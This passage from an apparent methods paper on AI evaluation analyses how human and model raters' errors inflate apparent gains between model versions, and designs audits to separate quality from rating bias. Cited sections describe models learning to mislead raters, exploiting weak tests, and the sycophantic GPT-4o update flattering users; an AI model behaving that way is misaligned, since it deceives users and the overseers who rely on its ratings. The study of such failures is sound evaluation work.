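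A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product seem worse. The judge changed in 120 runs, and the product also declined in 60 of them. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 29 of the 120 runs. This fell to 18 with a window of 150 and to 10 with a window of 300. On the second dataset, the counts were 5, 1 and 0, because the stricter prompt lowered scores more there and the change showed up sooner in the reference set.

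The method fails when the judge re-scores references too rarely. One set of runs used an artificially harsher judge, 50 reference items and a re-score after every 20 outputs. In these runs, the method attributed rating changes to the product in 48 of 60 cases where only the judge had changed. With 200 items and a re-score after every five outputs, it made no such mistakes on the same dataset.

If each re-score after the judge changes multiplies the total by 1.075, the total takes 64 re-scores to reach 100. That means waiting for 320 outputs if every fifth output brings a re-score, or 1,280 if only every twentieth does. The product monitor may raise its own alarm long before then. Checking more of the product's outputs makes this mistake more likely, because the monitor then reacts sooner to the judge's lower scores. A developer who strengthens the product monitor therefore also has to re-score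 references more often.

### When the judge is a person

Ville's theorem applies only if an unchanged judge's expected gap on the next re-score does not depend on earlier re-scores. This assumption is reasonable for a language model that starts each scoring task afresh. A person who repeats a remembered score violates it. Someone who learns the official label may start to match it, which changes the gap and can raise an alarm even though they rate other outputs as before. A tired rater may be harsh for an hour and build up evidence of a change that is gone the next morning.

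With Li's settings, a stream of 1,200 outputs includes 240 re-scores of 200 reference items. A single rater doing all of them would see about 70% of the set, and many items more than once. If the developer divides the work among 40 raters, each re-scores only six items, and the software can prevent anyone from seeing the same item twice. The judge is then the whole pool, whose average score can shift when harsh raters leave and lenient ones join, even if no individual has changed. The developer should therefore record who gave each score.

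A developer who wants to avoid repeats may re-score references less often, but the method fails when they do. A larger reference set is better, though it costs more to label. The developer can also make items harder to recognise. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients' characteristics and swapped which patient appeared on the left. Swapping sides works just as well for comparing two chatbot answers, but shuffling the sentences of an answer would change its quality. Zhang and colleagues did not tell participants that an idea would reappear, and most participants waited more than a week before seeing it again, but the study still could not rule out an effect of familiarity.

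An alarm is also harder to act on when the judge is a person. A company can often ask the supplier which version of an automated judge it is using, or return to an earlier one, but people cannot return to an earlier standard. Because the alarm combines S and E, the company also cannot tell from it whether the raters changed through working with the model or along with everyone else. A lack of alarms gives only limited reassurance, since old reference items cannot reveal errors that raters make only on the newest version's outputs.

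## Errors that unexposed raters and reference sets both miss

Raters can judge every stored output just as they did last year and still misjudge the new ones. Suppose that two versions of a coding model each fail on half their tasks, but the newer version's faulty code looks tidier, so raters approve 30% of it instead of 20%, which raises that version's approval rate. The reference set contains none of the tidier code, so its ratings stay the same. Raters who have never worked with the model find the code just as convincing as experienced raters do, so the gap between the two groups is zero. Randomizing who sees the model's suggestions doesn't reveal the error either.

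In the equation for the mean rating, this is a rise in the version-specific error, B. For pass-or-fail verdicts, B has an exact form. Let p be the share of a version's outputs that really succeed. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successes that raters approve, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that they approve. Then

B = FPR × (1 − p) − (1 − TPR) × p

B is the share of all outputs that raters wrongly approve minus the share they wrongly reject. In the example, if raters approve 90% of successes from both versions, B rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

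### How a false gain arises

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, works out how such errors affect a comparison between two versions. The paper is about language models used as judges, but the algebra also applies to people. A judge approves a share TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) of a version's outputs. Let J = TPR − FPR, which measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves both equally often. Subtracting the old version's approval rate from the new one's, and then subtracting the true difference in success, gives the comparison error:

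error = ΔTPR × p(new) + ΔFPR × (1 − p(new)) − (1 − J(old)) × (true difference)

The first two terms are the differential error, which is zero if the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. The last term reflects attenuation, which occurs when ordinary mistakes shrink a real difference. With a constant TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.20, J is 0.70, so a true gain of 10 percentage points appears as a gain of 7.

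In the coding example, the true difference is zero and only FPR changes, so the approval rate rises from 0.55 to 0.60, an error of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. Even if the new version succeeded on 45% of tasks instead of 50%, raters would approve 0.90 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 57% of its outputs, two points more than for the old version. The approval rate would fall only if the success rate dropped by more than eight points.

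A developer might try to correct for raters' mistakes by measuring TPR and FPR on labelled outputs from the old version. The standard correction subtracts FPR from the approval rate and divides the result by J. For the old version, this gives (0.55 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.50, which is correct. For the new version, it gives (0.60 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.57. The correction removes attenuation but also divides the differential error by J, so the false gain grows from 0.05 to about 0.07.

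### Thirty-five coding agents

To measure the size of the differential error in practice, Li used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. Each submission combined a model with mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets the model work on a computer. Each project's tests had already shown whether each submission's patches (code changes) solved the problem. Li selected 250 tasks and 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, then asked language models to judge each patch from only the task description and the patch itself. One of the four judges stopped responding partway through, so the main analysis uses GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

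Three judges and 20 pairs give 60 comparisons. In 32 of them, the differential error was large enough to detect after correcting for multiple tests. A simulated judge whose errors depended on the task but not on the version met the same standard in only about 1% of comparisons. On average, the real judges overstated the new version's gain by 2.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 4.2), and the error averaged 3.8 points when its direction was ignored. In one case, the solve rate of an updated configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.4 points lower than its predecessor's, but two judges scored the update 8.0 and 9.6 points higher.

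Correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges were poor at telling good patches from bad ones (J was typically between 0.19 and 0.38), so the correction multiplied any differential error by roughly three to five. It also magnified sampling noise, but noise does not explain the whole result, because the error grew 5.2-fold, compared with 1.7-fold for the simulated judge. For Claude Opus 5.5, the judge that dropped out, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the tasks it completed.

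On the same tasks, the judges also approved failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' tendency to accept its failures averaged 0.82. Li later found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, though on the same 250 tasks. If the pattern holds generally, a developer whose models are improving should expect B to shift in the new version's favour at many releases, rather than at random.

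The effect on release decisions was milder than these figures suggest. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judges' verdicts showed a significant improvement that the tests did not confirm, and in three they missed one that the tests did confirm. None of the 20 updates made the agent significantly worse, so no judge could have mistaken a significant decline for a significant improvement. The simulated judge disagreed with the tests in about 33% of comparisons, compared with 18% for the real judges, probably because the real judges gave stronger agents extra credit, which offset some of the attenuation. The main risk for a developer is therefore overconfidence about small gains.

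The tests are sometimes wrong too. Li asked another model, GPT-5.5, to review a sample of patches with the maintainers' own solution in view. It disputed the test result for 23% of the patches that failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, and for 49% of those that passed but that most judges had rejected. Where the judges unanimously agreed with the tests, it disputed about 3% of the results. The judges' true error rates are therefore uncertain. The reviewer did not dispute stronger agents' failures more often than weaker agents', which suggests that faulty tests did not create the link with capability. But the reviewer was also a language model, and no human had yet checked the patches.

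These judges could not run the code, as human raters often can. When a judge has limited information, its errors can differ between versions even if the outputs are equally persuasive. In *OSReward* (2026), an automated judge assessed computer-use agents from the last five screenshots of each run. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 on runs longer than 16 steps, because the judge could not confirm from those screenshots that the agent had finished a long task. Such a judge would approve a new version more often simply because its runs were longer.

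### When the judge measures something else

A version can also lose credit for reasons unrelated to the outcome the developer wants to measure. Li compared two customer-service agents, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on simulated retail conversations. The GPT-4o agent made the right changes to the shop's database 9.0 points less often than the Claude agent, but GPT-6 Sol scored it 17.8 points higher. The shop's policy prohibited agents from using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn, which the Claude agent did in every conversation. The database check did not cover this rule, whereas GPT-6 Sol cited it in 32% of its rejections of the Claude agent's successful conversations.

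If the policy matters, the judge was right to penalise the Claude agent. The size of B depends on what the developer counts as success, so the developer has to decide that before measuring B. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem among human raters in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Some raters take "helpful" to mean informative, while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who always uses the first meaning will rate very consistently, so repeating items will not reveal that the developer intended the second.

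### Do people make the same mistakes?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one based on people's assessments of arguments for this kind of question. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which they chose to imitate the simple checks people tend to run.

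They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. They didn't tell either group whether an output came from before or after training. The first group had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program. The false-positive rates in the table cover only tasks on which both versions were wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
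|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The raters were new recruits who did not know which version they were judging, much like the unexposed raters a developer would hire, yet they approved far more of the later version's failures than of the earlier version's. They spent slightly longer on the later programs (an average of 558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being careless. But the later version's faulty programs often passed all the tests that raters wrote, and were harder to read. A model trained directly on correctness misled people much less often.

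In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward models never saw the passages. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could mainly learn to persuade. When they repeated the training using the general reward model, with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up.

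The critics repeated only one of the three settings, and without human raters. In the version of the critique titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if cut-off text explained most of the effect for programs. In a reply on the same page, the original researchers defend the set-up as realistic, pointing out that many companies also shorten inputs and that people with little time can't check a long source either.

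The critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading. It matters less for the reliability of unexposed raters, because people did approve the trained models' wrong answers more often, whatever led the models to write them.

A 200-person study in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives separate evidence that first impressions can hide large differences. Participants asked a chatbot about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The study compared two chatbots, one trained on feedback given immediately after a conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model supplied the feedback in both cases, so the study gives little evidence about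 training on real people's ratings.

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 and 3.69. Once people knew the outcomes, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. If the later ratings reflect true quality, people had initially overrated the first chatbot by 1.09 points and rated the second almost accurately. A developer relying on first ratings would have slightly preferred the first chatbot, even though 64% of its buyers regretted their purchase, compared with 23% for the second.

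Presentation alone can also change approval. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them correct. People accepted 57.3% of answers shown without an explanation and 66.0% of those shown with an argument in their favour. A developer whose new version only added such arguments could therefore see approval rise by nearly nine points. Most of the gain came from correct answers, of which people accepted 75% with an argument and 61% without. The paper's figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose by only three to five points, which could easily be due to chance with 25 people per condition.

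### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' ratings conflicted with expert opinion when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

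An A/B test doesn't separate quality from version-specific error, and here the users' approval seems to have included a large version-specific error, at least by OpenAI's own standard of quality. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The testers who noticed something wrong were experienced model designers. If OpenAI had treated their lower opinion as an exposure effect and corrected for it, it would have discarded the best warning it had. But the testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI published no figures on how often such impressions had been wrong in the past, so we cannot tell from this episode how much weight they deserve in general. The company has since said that it will block launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good, and that it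 will test for flattery before each release.

### Auditing the outcomes of both versions

A developer needs an outcome audit of current outputs to separate Q from B. The developer draws tasks at random from those the model is meant to handle, runs both versions on every task, and checks both outputs against the real result, for example by running hidden tests on code. The average difference in outcomes estimates the true gain without using ratings. If raters also score the audited outputs without seeing the results, the developer can calculate TPR, FPR and B for each version.

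Using the same tasks for both versions saves many labels, because the versions will succeed or fail together on most of them. Let d be the share of tasks on which exactly one version succeeds, and let Δ be the true difference in success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the developer needs about

n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²)/Δ²

tasks. If d is 0.25, a difference of 10 points requires about 190 tasks and a difference of 5 points about 780, each with two outputs to check. With success rates near 50%, using different tasks for each version would require about 1,560 tasks per version to detect the same 5-point difference.

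These figures apply to performance on future tasks. Li calculates that a developer who only wants to know which version does better on a fixed pool of 300 tasks can detect a 5-point difference by checking 217 of them. But even checking all 300 would not reliably establish that the difference extends to other tasks.

Measuring a change in raters' errors can take even more work. To detect a rise in FPR from 0.20 to 0.30 with the same reliability, the developer would need about 290 failed outputs from each version. If half of all outputs fail, that means auditing about 580 tasks. A smaller audit can still help check whether an apparent gain is real, but seeing no change in FPR would be weak evidence that it had stayed the same.

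### How little an automated judge saves

A developer might hope to check fewer outcomes by combining them with an automated judge's verdicts, which are cheap enough to collect on every task. A method called prediction-powered inference does this without assuming that the judge is accurate. Its estimate of the true gain is

(true gain on audited tasks) + λ × (judged gain on all tasks − judged gain on audited tasks)

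where λ is the weight given to the judge. Suppose the new version's true gain is 5 points on the audited tasks, while its judged gain is 10 points on those tasks and 8 points on the whole pool. The audited tasks seem to have favoured the new version slightly. With λ at 0.3, the estimate falls to 5 + 0.3 × (8 − 10) = 4.4 points. If the judge overstates the gain equally on audited and unaudited tasks, the overstatement cancels. Because the developer chose the audited tasks at random, the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge favours one version.

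Adding the judge multiplies the number of future tasks needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation across tasks between the judged difference and the true one. In Li's data on web agents, the median ρ was 0.46, which would reduce 778 tasks to 613. For the coding agents it was only 0.21, which would save less than 5% of tasks. In simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, adding the judge narrowed the 95% interval from 14.9 points to 14.2.

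Judges help so little because the comparison depends entirely on the tasks where the versions' outcomes differ. A judge can be fairly accurate overall by recognising hopeless and easy tasks, but this does not help to compare the versions. On the tasks where outcomes differed, the judges in Li's study were worse than usual at telling success from failure.

Li suggests 40 tasks as a rough minimum for an audit that uses a judge, because the usual confidence intervals are too narrow in smaller samples. Automated judges are more useful for choosing which versions to audit than for replacing the audit.

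### Errors in the audit itself

An outcome check can also be wrong, and its errors matter most on hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for how often a solution that passes an automatic check is nevertheless incorrect. If a model solves a task correctly with probability α, and the check passes a share ε of incorrect solutions, then the incorrect share of passing solutions is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

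If a check passes every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones (ε = 5%), about 5% of the solutions that pass are wrong when the model succeeds half the time, but 49% are wrong when it succeeds one time in twenty. Human experts reviewed mathematical solutions that had passed the paper's automatic check and found that 28% to 49% were wrong. The share was higher for problems where the model had needed more attempts to pass.

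An audit should therefore give both versions one attempt per task. If the new version gets ten attempts and the developer keeps any that pass, it has ten chances to exploit a weak check. The audit should also use different tests from those used in training. A model that learned to pass two easy tests, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, may do well on similar tests without writing better programs. Reviewing a random sample of passes and failures by hand gives some idea of how often the check is wrong and whether it favours one version.

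### When no outcome is available

Advice, summaries and essays usually have no pass-or-fail test. A developer can instead have experts review a small random sample slowly, with access to sources and without knowing which version wrote each output. The experts' verdicts replace outcomes in the calculations above. Two experts should independently review some of the outputs, because their agreement shows how far the verdicts can be trusted. In the web-agent data that Li used, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs they both labelled.

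Experts may miss a well-hidden error even with extra time, so the developer should check whether the extra time makes a difference. Suppose quick reviewers approve 60% of the old version's answers and 66% of the new version's, while slow reviewers approve 55% and 54%. With slower review, approval falls by 5 points for the old version and 12 for the new one, so the new version's apparent gain probably comes from faults that quick reviewers miss. Giving reviewers arguments on both sides may also help. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the case for and against each answer judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw only the answer.

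A developer can also insert similar factual errors into good outputs from both versions and count how many the raters miss. If they miss 20% in the old version's style and 30% in the new one's, the new style probably makes mistakes harder to see. Such tests are less informative about the mistakes a model makes on its own. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had been almost perfect at recognising bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the faulty programs of their own trained model.

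Planted flaws also make false alarms harder to count, because an output without the planted error may contain a different one. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), human reviewers examined 25 answers that a judge had flagged although they appeared to avoid the planted false claim. The judge had found another real error in 22 of them, and none of the 25 was a clear false alarm, so counting them all as mistakes would have understated the judge's accuracy.

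Delayed results are closer to a true outcome audit. A company can randomly assign users to two versions and ask weeks later whether the advice worked, or check whether customers returned what they bought, much as the Swedish mammography trial used cancers that appeared after screening. The company should follow up a random sample from each group and record who does not reply, since people who took bad advice may be more or less likely to answer. By the time the results arrive, the company may already have replaced both versions. It can still measure how far the early ratings of those versions were wrong, but using that error to correct the next version's ratings would repeat the mistake of reusing old error rates.

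## A joint design that separates quality from shaped feedback

An outcome audit can show how much of a new version's lead is real, but not why the raters' scores have changed. A developer who trains on those scores needs to know both. A single evaluation round that combines an audit, unexposed raters and a reference set can estimate every term in the equation for R. The worked example below uses hypothetical numbers.

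### Four averages and an audit

In period 1, before anyone has worked with the model, the developer stores a random sample of version 1's outputs, recruits a pool of raters and randomly splits them into three groups. The baseline group rates the stored outputs immediately and gives them an average of 4.50. The experienced group works with the model until period 2, while the unexposed group has no contact with it. Because the split was random, the experienced and unexposed groups would also have rated version 1 at about 4.50 in period 1.

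In period 2, version 2 answers the same prompts as version 1, since different prompts would add differences in difficulty to the comparison, as *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out. The experienced and unexposed groups then rate both versions' outputs, mixed together and unlabelled. No rater should see both answers to one prompt, because participants in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) lowered their scores for a revised answer after seeing the original, although they still preferred the revision. Each rater therefore gets version 1's answers to half of their prompts and version 2's answers to the other half, and another rater gets the reverse.

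| Average rating in period 2 | Version 2 | Stored version 1 | Version 2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced raters | 5.10 | 4.75 | 0.35 |
| Unexposed raters | 4.75 | 4.40 | 0.35 |
| Gap between groups | 0.35 | 0.35 | |

The terms follow by subtraction:

E = 4.75 − 4.40 = 0.35 on the stored outputs, and 5.10 − 4.75 = 0.35 on the new ones

ΔS = 4.40 − 4.50 = −0.10

ΔQ + ΔB = 4.75 − 4.40 = 0.35

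They add up to 0.35 − 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.60, which is the rise a developer would see by comparing the experienced raters' 5.10 with the original 4.50. Estimating the three unknowns takes only three comparisons. The design provides a fourth, which tests whether exposure affects both versions' outputs equally.

To split the lead of 0.35, the developer has to convert the audit's result into rating points. Suppose 50% of version 1's outputs succeed and 60% of version 2's do. Unexposed raters give version 1's successes an average of 5.15 and its failures 3.65, a difference of 1.50 points. The improvement of ten percentage points therefore accounts for 0.15 points of the lead, and the other 0.20 is version-specific error. The error comes entirely from version 2's failures, which the raters score at 4.15 instead of 3.65. Failures make up 40% of version 2's outputs, so the extra 0.50 points per failure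 raises its average by 0.20.

Quality therefore accounts for a quarter of the original rise. This conversion counts only success as quality. If version 2's successes were also clearer and raters rated them higher for it, the calculation would count that increase as error unless the audit also measured clarity.

### What each guard would have reported alone

| Guard used alone | Comparison | Apparent gain | What the gain contains |
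|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.10 − 4.50 | 0.60 | All four terms |
| Suggestions hidden from a random half of experienced raters | 4.98 − 4.50 | 0.48 | All four terms, minus the suggestions' direct effect |
| Reference set, rated by experienced raters | 5.10 − 4.75 | 0.35 | Quality and version-specific error |
| Unexposed raters in both periods | 4.75 − 4.50 | 0.25 | Quality, version-specific error and shared standard |
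| Outcome audit | 60% − 50% success | 0.15 | Quality |

Tracking an old version that the developer keeps running would give the same 0.35 as the reference set, as long as new prompts were no harder than the old ones.

Of the guards that rely on ratings, unexposed raters come closest to the true gain, but only because the stricter standard happens to cancel half of the version-specific error. If the standard had risen by 0.10 instead, they would have reported a gain of 0.45. The reference set gives the right lead, but the stored outputs' ratings rose by 0.25, so the developer would conclude that people had become more generous, when people who had not used the model had become stricter. The audit gives the right gain but does not show whether the experienced raters' scores are safe to train on.

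### When an assumption fails

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Experienced: version 2, version 1 | Unexposed: version 2, version 1 | E from version 2, version 1 | Apparent ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 5.10, 4.75 | 4.75, 4.40 | 0.35, 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Exposure raises only the new style | 5.10, 4.40 | 4.75, 4.40 | 0.35, 0 | −0.10 |
| Unexposed raters have 40% of the exposure effect | 5.10, 4.75 | 4.89, 4.54 | 0.21, 0.21 | +0.04 |
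| All raters know the stored outputs' old scores | 5.10, 4.50 | 4.75, 4.50 | 0.35, 0 | 0 |

If exposure raises ratings only for outputs in the new version's style, the two estimates of E disagree. A developer with only experienced raters and a reference set would see ratings of the stored outputs fall from 4.50 to 4.40, conclude that raters had become stricter, and raise the estimate of version 2's gain from 0.60 to 0.70, which would make the error worse. Version 2's lead of 0.35 among unexposed raters is still a sound estimate of ΔQ + ΔB.

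A leaked reference set also makes the estimates of E disagree. A sign of the leak is that the stored outputs still average 4.50 in both groups. But if the shared standard had not changed, a leak would produce the same averages as exposure that favoured only the new style, and the developer would need a sealed reserve of old outputs to tell them apart. Experienced and unexposed raters would agree on the reserve if exposure favoured only the new style, but would differ by 0.35 if the regular set had leaked.

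Partial exposure doesn't show up in the ratings, because the two estimates of E agree and all the terms still add up to 0.60. The developer would believe that exposure had added 0.21 rather than 0.35 and that the shared standard had risen slightly. The developer can detect the problem only by checking records of what people have used.

Noncompliance with the assigned condition is common in online studies. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of a control group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers found direct evidence, such as fragments of a chatbot conversation, for 6%, and inferred the other 7% from abrupt jumps in word count. Some people in the treatment group did not use AI either, so actual use differed between the groups by only about 70 percentage points. With that difference in use, an exposure effect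 of 0.35 would appear as a gap of about 0.25 between the groups.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends logging actual use, which lets the developer correct for it. In the table's example, dividing 0.21 by 0.60 recovers the 0.35, but real logs don't record what people read elsewhere.

Two errors can also cancel each other out. Experience might raise people's average rating by 0.20 because they come to like the new style, and lower it by 0.20 because they learn to spot faults. All four averages would then match the first row of the table. Scores on audited outputs could reveal this, just as they can separate skill from leniency.

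If the prompts leak into version 2's training data, even the audit won't reveal it, because version 2 really performs better on those prompts. Raters and auditors will both report an improvement that won't extend to other tasks. A developer who can still run version 1 should give both versions some new prompts each round and check whether version 2's lead shrinks on them.

### Adding randomized suggestions

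The experienced raters in the example could all see an AI assistant's suggestions. Hiding the suggestions from a random half lowers that half's average for version 2 by 0.12, to 4.98. The remaining 0.23 of the exposure effect comes from the raters' history, which includes both ordinary work with the model and earlier suggestions.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a design that can separate the two. In their "stepped double wedge", some people always see suggestions, some never do, some start at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates. With two periods, the design needs four groups, all of whom work with the model in other ways. Their average ratings of version 2 might be:

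| Suggestions in period 1 | Suggestions in period 2 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5.10 |
| No | Yes | 5.00 |
| Yes | No | 4.98 |
| No | No | 4.90 |

Suggestions add 0.10 to ratings when people first see them (5.00 − 4.90) and another 0.10 once people are used to them (5.10 − 5.00). After the suggestions stop, 0.08 remains (4.98 − 4.90). Unexposed raters gave 4.75, so ordinary work with the model accounts for 0.15 (4.90 − 4.75). Hiding suggestions during rating would therefore remove 0.12 of the exposure effect (5.10 − 4.98), and never showing them would remove 0.20. Removing the remaining 0.15 requires unexposed raters.

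Wang and Baiocchi also work out how large each group should be. With two periods, the group that never sees suggestions appears in three of the four comparisons they want to make. The group that always sees them and the group that starts late each appear in two, and the group that stops seeing them appears in one. The best sizes are proportional to the square roots of these counts. Out of 100 overseers, about 31 should never see suggestions, 25 should always see them, 25 should start in period 2, and 18 should stop.

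The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same, so the assistant must not change between periods even though the version under review does. It also leaves few people in each group, so it is a poor choice for a small team. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

### Spending a fixed rating budget

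More ratings help little if they come from the same few people or concern the same few prompts. Within one group of raters, the variance of version 2's estimated lead is roughly

a²/(number of raters) + b²/(number of prompts) + 2c²/(ratings per version)

Here a measures how much raters differ in their relative liking for version 2, b measures how much its lead varies between prompts, and c is the remaining noise in one rating. General severity cancels because everyone rates both versions equally often. With a at 0.4 and b and c at 1, a budget of 1,000 ratings per version gives these 95% margins of error:

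| | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 raters | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 100 raters | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The margin cannot fall below 0.18 with only 20 raters, however many outputs they score, or below 0.20 with only 100 prompts, however many people score them.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit for language models acting as judges. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, a single judge drawn from a panel of six current models could not reach the conventional reliability threshold of 0.8 with any number of prompts, but five judges could. Asking judges to choose between two answers largely removed the limit, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. A developer who collects comparisons should randomize the order and also collect absolute ratings.

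Studies disagree on whether to collect more items or more ratings of each. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible for the same total number of ratings.

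The best number of raters per output seems to depend on the data and on what the developer wants to measure. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated model comparisons using real ratings. For conversations labelled for safety, measures that compared the full spread of opinion worked best with 100 raters per conversation. For comments labelled for toxicity, one rater per comment was best for several measures based on the most common label. When the simulation accounted for the same people having rated whole batches of comments, some measures needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500. The four-group design compares averages, so one rater from each group per output is a reasonable default.

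The other terms are harder to estimate because they compare different people. With 100 raters per group and the same spread in severity as in earlier examples, E and ΔS each have a margin of at least 0.14. The shift of −0.10 in the shared standard could therefore easily be chance, and it would take about 200 raters per group to distinguish it from zero. With the same 100 raters per group and 1,000 prompts, the difference between the two estimates of E has a margin of about 0.17. That is small enough to detect a disagreement between estimates of 0.35 and 0, but a disagreement of 0.15 would often go undetected.

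A developer does not know a, b and c in advance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot that varies every factor to find where most of the variance lies before choosing the numbers.

For the audit, *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a formula for the share of items to check when cheap ratings cover all of them:

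share = √[(cost of a rating/cost of an audit) × m/(V − m)]

V is the variance of the audited results, and m is the mean squared error of predicting them from the cheap ratings. Suppose an audit costs 50 times as much as a rating. If differences between versions in the cheap ratings have a correlation of 0.46 with the true differences, the median for web agents in Li's study of version-dependent errors, the developer should audit about 27% of tasks. If the correlation is 0.21, the figure for coding agents, the share rises to 66%.

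### Keeping guard ratings out of training

The experienced raters' scores on other prompts are the natural training data, because they are plentiful and a uniform exposure effect does not change which of two outputs scores higher. The round's estimates can also make absolute scores from different periods comparable. In the example, experienced raters in period 2 score the same outputs 0.25 higher than the baseline group did. An output they rate 5.20 would have received about 4.95 in period 1, so it would miss a cut-off of 5 for training data. The correction is a single number, so using it reveals almost nothing about individual guard ratings. If the two estimates of E disagree, no single correction is enough, and training on these scores may reinforce the new version's style.

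Ratings by the unexposed group, ratings of the stored outputs and audit results should stay out of training. If a reward model learns from the unexposed raters, the next version will learn to appeal to them, including by exploiting their mistakes. Suppose this adds 0.20 to the unexposed raters' ratings of that version but nothing to experienced raters' ratings. The gap between the two groups on the new version then falls from 0.35 to 0.15, and the effect of exposure appears smaller although it has not changed.

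One remedy is to train on one panel and test on another. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with two automated evaluators, so that a model trained on one evaluator's data is scored only by the other. With people, the developer can randomly divide the unexposed raters into a training panel and a guard panel, much as Ouyang and colleagues kept a separate group of labelers for evaluation. This catches a model that has fitted the quirks of particular raters, but not one that exploits mistakes common to all unexposed raters, so the audit has to stay separate as well.

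Choosing between versions with guard ratings also uses up the guard, as it does a reference set. The developer is safer choosing with other ratings and running the full round once, on the candidate it intends to release. If it later wants to train on some guard ratings, it should permanently remove the corresponding prompts and outputs from the guard.

### Designs that researchers have used or proposed

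Several published designs combine two or more of these elements, though none of those below includes them all. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews between March and August 2026. One who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the reviewer who had been there from the start. This difference hid the agent's progress. Its scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month in the raw data, but by 0.102 after adjusting for reviewer.

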